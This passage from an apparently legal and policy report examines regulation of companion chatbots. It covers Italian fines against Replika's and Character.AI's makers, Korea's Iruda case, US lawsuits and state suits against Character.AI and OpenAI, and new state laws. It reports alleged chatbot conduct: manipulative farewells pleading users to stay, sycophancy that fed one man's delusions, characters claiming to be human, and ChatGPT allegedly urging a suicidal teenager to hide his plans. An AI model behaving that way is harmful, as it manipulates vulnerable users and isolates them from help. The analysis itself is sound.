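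The snippets are still personal data if someone could recognise a person from them. Deleting a name from a message about a job interview, a belittling former boss and a sister who never listens may not be enough to prevent that. If they are personal data, Luka needs a valid legal ground for training on them, and the 2025 decision expressly left the question of whether it has one to the new inquiry. A finding against Luka could affect the model that Replika uses worldwide, whereas the 2023 order applied only in Italy.

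### Luka's appeal and the question of who may act

Luka has challenged the fine in court, and the Garante's website lists the challenge as pending. According to a note there, the Garante is not applying the additional penalty of publishing the sanction order in the meantime, which probably explains the gaps in the decision.

Luka's most promising argument may be about jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in a European Union country answers mainly to that country's authority, while a company without one can face the authority of every member state separately. Luka claimed that staff in the Netherlands made decisions about the product, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible. The Garante rejected this because Luka had supplied neither the name of a Dutch company nor any registration document, and Luka's terms of service mentioned only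 Delaware and San Francisco. The Garante also cited Luka's letter reporting that it had promptly blocked Italian users as evidence that Replika had been offered in Italy.

In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024 over ChatGPT. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court held the Garante had lost the power to decide the case because OpenAI by then had an establishment in Ireland. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape?* criticises the ruling because the alleged breaches took place before the Irish establishment existed. The Irish authority may have no power over them either, so a company could escape punishment for its early conduct by opening an office before it is fined.

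Luka can benefit from this only if it proves that it really had a European establishment by April 2025, and nothing the Garante has published shows that it has done so. Luka might also argue that the Garante took too long, which the court would have to decide. Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the same court overturned a sanction against the broadcaster Rai and held that the Garante has binding deadlines. More than nine months passed between Luka's answers and the charges, and another thirteen between the charges and the fine.

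Under the one-stop shop, a small companion app run from California is exposed to every data-protection authority in Europe, while a large company with a Dublin office deals mostly with one. This is perverse because the surveys of British teenagers suggest that much of the confiding happens on large companies' general-purpose chatbots.

### Iruda and Character.AI

South Korea had a comparable case two years before Italy, involving messages that people had never meant for a chatbot. In December 2020, the Seoul company Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. Scatter Lab already ran apps that analysed people's private messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, to tell them how a partner felt about them. It used about 9.4 billion of those messages, from some 600,000 people, to develop Iruda. The chatbot chose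 its replies from roughly 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and some users reported that the replies included what looked like real names and addresses.

Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda within weeks, amid an outcry as much about men's sexual abuse of the character and the chatbot's hateful remarks on minorities as about privacy. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. It held that users had not consented to their data being used to build a chatbot by accepting a line in the apps' terms about developing "new services". It also penalised Scatter Lab for collecting the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' permission. The breaches did not include the hate speech or the sexualised character, which Korean privacy law, like the GDPR, did not cover. Scatter Lab released a new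 version of Iruda in 2022.

In Korea, the people wronged were mostly those whose romantic messages had been used to build Iruda, a companion for strangers, and many of them may never have spoken to it. In Italy, they were Replika's own users. The inquiry into Luka's training is the part of the Italian case that most resembles the Korean one.

On 3 July 2026 the Garante fined a second companion company, Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The fine was €158,000, about 3% of Luka's. OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions weak safeguards for minors and weak age checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* lists breaches of the rules on informing users, default settings, assessing risks in advance, and appointing a representative in the European Union. It does not list Article 6 of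 the GDPR, on legal grounds for processing data, so the Garante did not penalise the company for processing the conversations without a legal ground. The investigation had begun in November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened investigation into Character Technologies over alleged GDPR violations*. By the time of the fine, the company had closed open-ended chat to minors.

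Fines are not the best measure of what privacy authorities achieve. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that when the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. Those changes did not depend on the fine that the court later annulled. Luka also introduced its age gate after the urgent order and rewrote its policy long before it owed any money. An order that cuts off a market gets a fast response, but the faults in Replika's age gate suggest that the response can be superficial unless someone tests it afterwards.

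### Affection, children and the proper use of privacy law

Rowan's makers could do everything the Garante has asked for by publishing a clear policy in Italian, stating when they delete conversations, naming a sound legal ground for processing data and keeping out every child. Rowan could still tell Ines at two in the morning that it was lonely and that her sister never listens. The GDPR would not give Ines a right to a companion that let her go to bed. She would be entitled to a copy of what the company held on her and, in many circumstances, to have it erased, which would also wipe Rowan's memory of her.

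A bolder authority might invoke the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair, arguing that it is unfair to use a user's confidences to stop them leaving. The Garante did not make this argument against Luka. Its formal findings rest on lawfulness and transparency, and it never gathered the evidence about the effects of particular replies that a fairness argument would have needed.

Critics can accuse the Garante of using privacy law to settle a question about morals or child safety, and they can point to the 2023 order as evidence. In it, the Garante objected to sexual content and argued that Replika's promises to improve users' mood increased the danger to vulnerable people. Neither is a data-protection breach in itself. The law firm DAC Beachcroft treated the order as an example of enforcing child safety through the GDPR. The Garante's press summary of its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*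 (2026) lists "relational" AI among the innovative fields in which the authority has intervened, a category based on how a product affects people's feelings, regardless of the data it collects.

The charge that the Garante was policing morals is weak. It never objected to adults having romances with chatbots, and it suspended the ban after Luka told it that a romantic version would return. The charge that it was acting on child safety is largely correct, but not much of an objection, because the GDPR requires companies to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which cover more than secrecy, and gives children special protection. The breaches were also real. A shopping app with the same sign-up page and privacy policy would have broken many of the same rules, though the Garante's president would have been very unlikely to shut it down overnight. The Garante seems to have acted so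 urgently because of the product's emotional character, but it could only make findings under data law.

Data-protection orders are poorly suited to the dangers of companion apps. To protect children from a sexualised chatbot, the Garante had to cut off adults' access too, and had to treat the harm to children as unnecessary processing of their data. An age gate, even one that works well, does not help a 19-year-old who is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

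## Lawsuits and consumer-protection actions

People harmed by a companion chatbot can sue its maker, as can bereaved parents and states acting for their consumers. They rely on general laws against dangerous products and dishonest trading, which protect adults as well as children and do not require a statute on chatbots. Courts decide whether the company was responsible, usually after the harm is done. Most of the known cases are American, and they have produced many allegations and some settlements but few rulings.

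### What a plaintiff must prove

The rules differ between American states. Florida's are a useful example because a Florida mother brought the best-known case against Character.AI, and Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, makes ten claims. The most relevant to a chatbot's personality are deception, unfair practice, defective design and failure to warn.

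Under Florida's consumer law, a company's statements, omissions or practices are deceptive if they are likely to mislead someone acting reasonably, to that person's detriment. Florida applies this test to the way ChatGPT talks as well as to OpenAI's advertising, arguing that "first-person pronouns, emotive language" and similar features falsely present ChatGPT as having human characteristics. On this theory, Rowan's remark that it had been lonely since lunchtime would be a false statement, and Rowan's maker could be liable. The maker would reply that Ines set Rowan up herself and knew it was a program. Florida's theory is also very broad, since almost every chatbot uses "I".

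A private plaintiff must also show that the deception caused an actual loss. The state can ask for an order to stop the practice and for up to $10,000 per wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

A practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody. The plaintiff has to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Rowan's plea for ten more minutes fits unfairness better than deception. But Rowan's maker could point out that users are free to close the app and cite the Harvard experiments in which a caring companion reduced loneliness.

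Defective design falls under strict liability, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have reduced those risks with a reasonable alternative design. It says little about that alternative beyond describing it as ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features". Someone suing a companion app could be more specific by citing Flourish, the wellness app that used no manipulative farewells in tests by De Freitas and colleagues.

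A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that it gave no adequate warning, and that this caused the injury. The claim fails if the user already understood the risk or never read the warnings the company gave. The claim is strongest when somebody else, such as a parent, could have acted on the warning. Ines lives alone, so only she could have acted on a warning about Rowan.

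Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove. Short experimental trials of chatbots reveal little about why a particular person died, so plaintiffs depend heavily on the conversations themselves. Florida quotes a suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The suit alleges that when Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans for someone to find, ChatGPT urged him to hide it and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If the quotation is accurate and complete, it is strong evidence that the chatbot drew him away from people who might have helped. A jury would still have to decide whether he would otherwise have lived.

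### The ruling against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, including with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not rule on what caused Sewell's death.

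Judge Conway first had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because strict liability applies only to products. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected strict liability claims over video games and Dungeons & Dragons. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the company's app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design rather than ideas it conveyed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to exclude indecent content, and also the decision to give characters human mannerisms, which brings a chatbot's personality within product law.

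Garcia's negligence claim also survived. The law doesn't usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital might, and Character Technologies did not. But Conway found that the company had a duty if Garcia's allegations were true, because it had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it. Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger was enough for the failure-to-warn claim. The deception claim rested on characters that insisted they were real people and others with labels such as "Therapist".

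Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let Garcia pursue claims that Google supplied a component of the product and aided Character Technologies. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that this reasoning could make anyone who supplies a language model strictly liable for what other companies build with it. Model makers might then refuse to supply small companion apps, or charge them for the risk.

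### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. The AEI, a Washington think tank, describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" behind the argument, including dismissals of suits over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also relied on its users' right to receive the characters' words. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway accepted that the company could assert this right for them. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the words were speech.

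She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company had not explained why a language model's text is expressive. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He cites an Illinois case, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which the court rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. He also argues that there is no real line between an app's design and its content, because designing an app is a form of expression and nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does.

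This criticism is persuasive when applied to a chatbot's personality. The sentence "I hate it when you go" results from a design decision, but a court that ordered the company to remove it would also be regulating what the chatbot could say. Design is easier to separate from content when the complaint is about a missing feature, such as an age check or a referral to a crisis line. Goldman argued that the lack of an age check can't be a defect either, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. But in June 2025, a month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, so the First Amendment no longer rules out every such requirement.

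A successful free speech defense wouldn't defeat every claim, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. A company that sold Rowan as safe for teenagers while knowing it wasn't could be liable even if the First Amendment protected all of Rowan's output.

In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman is arguing that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360 reports. That argument would matter to companion apps too, because their makers often say they couldn't have foreseen what one user among millions would do.

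### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue Facebook over another user's post. A chatbot maker might argue that the law protects it too, especially if it runs a service like Character.AI, where users write many of the characters and every reply responds to something a user typed.

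The argument looks weak because Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it, and a company whose model composes each sentence seems to fit that description. However, Park (2026), in *China Bans AI Companions for Minors as First-of-Kind Regulation Takes Effect*, goes too far in asserting that Section 230 no longer shields AI companies, and cites no ruling. Conway's decision was based on free speech and product law, so it doesn't settle whether Section 230 applies.

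A company would also struggle to use both defences at once, because if Rowan's words are the company's own protected speech, it can't easily claim that they are somebody else's content. Goldman suggests that this sort of problem explains why Character Technologies emphasised its users' right to listen. This argument let it avoid taking a position on who was speaking.

### What the settlements left undecided

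In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle with several families. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts five lawsuits. The agreement avoided a jury trial on whether the chatbots contributed to deaths.

It also makes it unlikely that a higher court will review Conway's reasoning in Garcia's case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that a company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately. Other courts may find Conway's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it because she is a trial judge. The litigation has not established whether a character's words are speech, whether human mannerisms are a defect, or how much responsibility Google bears, so the settlement doesn't answer these questions for Replika's makers.

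By settling, the families avoided the risk of losing on free-speech grounds, and the companies avoided a verdict that hundreds of other plaintiffs might have cited. The threat of liability seems to have influenced Character Technologies well before it settled, since the company had already closed open-ended chat to minors.

But damages are only useful if the company can pay them, and Character Technologies is now bankrupt. People whose claims it has not settled will probably have to compete with its other creditors, unless they can recover from an insurer or from Google.

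### States against Character.AI and OpenAI

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can sue even if no bereaved family has come forward. In August 2025, a coalition of 44 wrote to a dozen AI companies, including Luka. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes the letter, which cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children".

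Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under its consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Utah's June 2025 suit against Snap also covered My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot, but Snapchat is mainly a social network.

Florida's suit extended the approach to the most popular general-purpose chatbot, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Much of the suit concerns ChatGPT's personality. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and prolong conversations because longer use brings in training data and subscriptions. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI switched on by default, simulates a personal connection. The suit's most detailed example is Allan Brooks, whom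 ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The figures are good evidence of sycophancy in one disturbing case, but they don't show how common it is.

On 12 June, New York subpoenaed OpenAI for information on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026) in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. In September, the Canadian province of British Columbia sued the company. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts. Arizona was the only one of them without a Republican attorney general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The others were Kansas, Iowa, Nebraska, Montana, Idaho, Arkansas and West Virginia.

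The eight states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and made it agreeable to win their trust. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discouraged them from telling parents or friends. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also make a demand that goes well beyond ordinary consumer protection. They want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its alignment with human values can be demonstrated, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

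OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, though no system is perfect. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. These figures are plausible and broadly match Ofcom's finding that few British children use chatbots for company. But they aren't enough to refute the states' case, because an average can't rule out serious harm to a small number of heavy users.

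OpenAI also said that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This position is self-interested, but lawsuits do have the weakness that they bind only the companies sued. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's use of Facebook and Instagram. Levy notes that its safety measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A settlement with OpenAI could change ChatGPT's character for its many users without changing any dedicated companion app.

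### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to hand over information about their companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they evaluated the chatbots' safety, how they limited children's use and harm to children, and what they told users and parents about the risks. The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land.

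The FTC opened the inquiry under its power to conduct studies, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry is therefore not an accusation, and it can't by itself lead to a fine. Such studies can take years. The FTC began one on social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

Three advocacy organisations had sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Replika eight months before it issued these orders. Mills reports that they accused Replika's developer, Luka, of deceptive marketing, faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics that exploited users' vulnerabilities. Mills wrongly lists the complaint among events that establish "concrete legal liability". Anyone can complain to the FTC, and a complaint doesn't oblige Luka to do anything or show that the accusations are true. Luka was not among the seven companies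 in the later inquiry.

### Consumer law in Europe

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans deceiving consumers. SciencesPo's DIGILAW law clinic in Paris and the European consumers' organisation BEUC examined how well the directive fits companion chatbots. Under the directive, a practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and leads them to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. If a company targets an identifiable vulnerable group, the practice is judged by its effect on the average member of that group.

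The clinic and BEUC think that advertising a chatbot as having human qualities, as Character.AI did with its former slogan "AI that feels alive", might break these rules. Their argument resembles Florida's about ChatGPT but is easier to defend, because it concerns a company's claims about its product rather than every time the chatbot says "I". The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes claims that an app can cure an illness, which could cover a companion sold as a treatment for depression.

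The clinic and BEUC see a gap in the directive when the manipulation is part of a product's design. The directive assumes that the average consumer is well informed and makes rational choices, which poorly describes someone who has confided in the same character every night for four months. European Commission guidance from 2021 helps by recognising that interfaces can be manipulative and that vulnerability can depend on circumstances, but the clinic and BEUC doubt that the directive goes far enough. They see a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative AI only if it causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but in their view this leaves out loneliness and grief. They want the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features outright.

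Their evidence about the apps themselves is thinner. Over six weeks they tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI by posing as three invented users. When the tester hinted at being younger than the declared age, Replika asked the user to confirm they were over 18, while the other two continued the conversation. They concluded that Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency, and that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. But each invented user talked to only one app, so some of the differences may come from the users' stories rather than the apps.

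The clinic and BEUC also want to make it easier for victims to claim compensation for psychological harm. A revised EU directive on product liability will partly do this for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to mental health. A European plaintiff in Garcia's position would therefore not have to argue over whether an app is a product. She would still need to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right.

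## American state laws on what a companion chatbot may do

American state legislatures have begun to write rules for every companion chatbot offered to their residents, whereas a lawsuit binds only the company sued. The first of these laws, in 2025, mostly required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine. A law that New York's governor signed in October 2026 goes further and forbids companies to let a chatbot flatter a child, give the child an opinion or bring up something the child confided the day before.

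### Reminders and crisis protocols

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects both adults and children. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a clear message that the user is not communicating with a human. The message must appear at the start of a conversation, though this opening message is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) prohibits offering a companion without a crisis protocol. The company must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must then refer the user to a service such as the 988 hotline.

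If Ines lived in New York, she would see one reminder that Rowan is a program, which she already knows, during their few minutes together at two in the morning. Rowan could still say "I hate it when you go" after the reminder.

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, came into force on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system is capable of, it doesn't matter how the maker markets it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition is slightly broader than New York's, which also refers to keeping a user's history and sending unsolicited prompts.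 SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service and similar work, video-game characters that can't discuss anything outside the game, and voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship. ChatGPT doesn't clearly fit any of these exemptions, and neither does the customised Claude that Vera in Massachusetts fell in love with.

Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a crisis protocol and publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. These duties are narrow enough that a chatbot could still tell a 14-year-old that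 it loved them.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. These figures could be valuable because the trials of chatbots were too small to detect rare crises, but they will show only how often a company's software flagged a possible crisis.

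In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064. According to a California Legislature digest, the bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. In his veto message, which a later California Legislature analysis reproduces, Newsom objected to "such broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools".

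### How the states' laws differ

By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, which *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol. Most apply only to chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain relationships, but five states cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

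Washington's law is unusual in requiring companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including adults, whereas several other states forbid this only with minors. The Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI that told a journalist "I am quite human" would break Washington's rule whatever the journalist's age, even if the screen also displayed a reminder that it was an AI.

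Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection, usually by requiring "reasonable measures" against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence. These duties generally apply when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks users their age can escape some of them. Colorado and Georgia try to close this gap by requiring companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia's requirement is only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

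Connecticut instead bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside tightly defined exceptions. A company can therefore be at fault before its chatbot has harmed or even spoken to anyone. Newsom vetoed a similar test in California. The effect of Connecticut's rule will depend on how courts read "capable". If they read it literally, hardly any chatbot could pass, because a determined teenager can get a language model to say many things. If they instead consider what a bot does in ordinary use, the rule would mainly reward companies that test carefully.

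If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has supplied a hotline number, Oregon requires an "additional intervention" based on "clinical best practices and expertise", so someone with medical knowledge has to help decide what the chatbot does next. Under most of the other state laws, a company could arguably comply by supplying the number again. Tobey and colleagues say that only Hawaii's law refers to clinical practice in a comparable way, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. They overlook California's SB 243, which also requires such methods.

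Several states also ban chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Colorado extends the ban to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Its attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues think these may shape how the state enforces its law.

### California's risk assessments and audits

Newsom signed a second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI. OpenAI still supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion but adds far stricter rules for users under 18.

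From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion in California. It has to consider:

- physical or financial harm;
- severe psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

A company must describe how it tested for these harms, justify relying only on publicly available tests if it did so, and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. The list of harms does not name emotional dependence, and a company could argue that a child who has come to prefer a chatbot to friends hasn't suffered "severe" harm.

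Another part of the law, which deals more directly with dependence, requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. The chatbot also may not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks, or ask for gifts and purchases to keep the relationship going. The rule on breaks would cover Rowan's "Stay ten more minutes." It is the best supported of these rules, since De Freitas and colleagues showed in an experiment that such pleas keep people talking.

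SB 1119 also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Persistent memory and push notifications are off, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. For 16- and 17-year-olds, however, a company may leave memory on if it has effective controls, such as stopping the chatbot from returning to risky topics. In a letter urging Newsom to sign, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". The evidence for restricting memory is thin, since memory mostly made no difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though that trial covered only adults.

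If a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the statute lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company must notify a parent where practicable if it knows that the child's conversations with the chatbot have led to death or serious self-harm. Lecher describes a less flexible rule, reporting that a company must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

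By 1 January 2029, and every two years after that, an independent auditor must check whether the company has followed the law. The company sends a summary of the audit to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents will depend heavily on the company's own summary.

Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This probably exempts nearly every dedicated companion app, including some where manipulative farewells were most common. The audit requirement still applies to the companies whose general-purpose chatbots most teenagers use, and which can best afford it.

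Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Business groups had wanted a milder law. In April 2026, a coalition opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, though the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction". Legislators later removed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, punitive damages, and the automatic delivery of full audit reports to the attorney general. Large companies may also gain from such a law. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026), the lawyer Kandi Parsons explains that companies that pay for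 safety controls generally want their competitors to face the same requirements.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminders. The replacements start in July 2027, but the bill doesn't delay the deletion, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January. Californian children may therefore have fewer specific protections for six months than they have now, which looks like a drafting mistake.

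### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's second companion law, S9051B, passed the state Assembly unanimously (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, giving companies about nine weeks to prepare before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a news release announcing the law, Hochul said that no company should offer children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend "to be their friend or more" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

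The statute, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not provide to anyone under 18. They are features that:

1. suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
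3. present its replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals;
4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
5. raise the user's emotions, unprompted, in a way that goes beyond a direct response;
6. use health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
7. deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
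9. endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help;
11. put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

If Ines were 15, almost everything Rowan told her that night would be illegal in New York. Specific bans cover the talk of loneliness, the declaration of love, the flattery and the reminder about her old boss. The remark about her sister might also count as encouraging her to isolate herself.

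The law is harder to apply to ordinary conversation. "I missed you today" plainly suggests a human emotion, but so, taken literally, do "I'm so sorry about your dog" and "I'm excited to read your story", which polite assistants write all the time. The ban on posing as a person also covers fictional characters and real people, so it may prevent a history app from letting a child interview a chatbot that claims to be Abraham Lincoln.

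The law bars a chatbot from giving a child its opinion, even when the child asks for it. If a girl pastes in two endings for a short story and asks which is better, the chatbot may not reply, "I like the second one more." But it could presumably reply that the second ending resolves the plot more clearly, which would influence her just as much, so the law in such cases mainly changes the chatbot's phrasing.

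New York's statute doesn't define flattery. "You're the smartest kid I've ever talked to" would count under any definition, but it is unclear whether a chatbot may write "That's a really clever way to solve it" when the solution is clever. California's rule avoids this problem by covering only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". New York's first draft, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but legislators dropped that limit.

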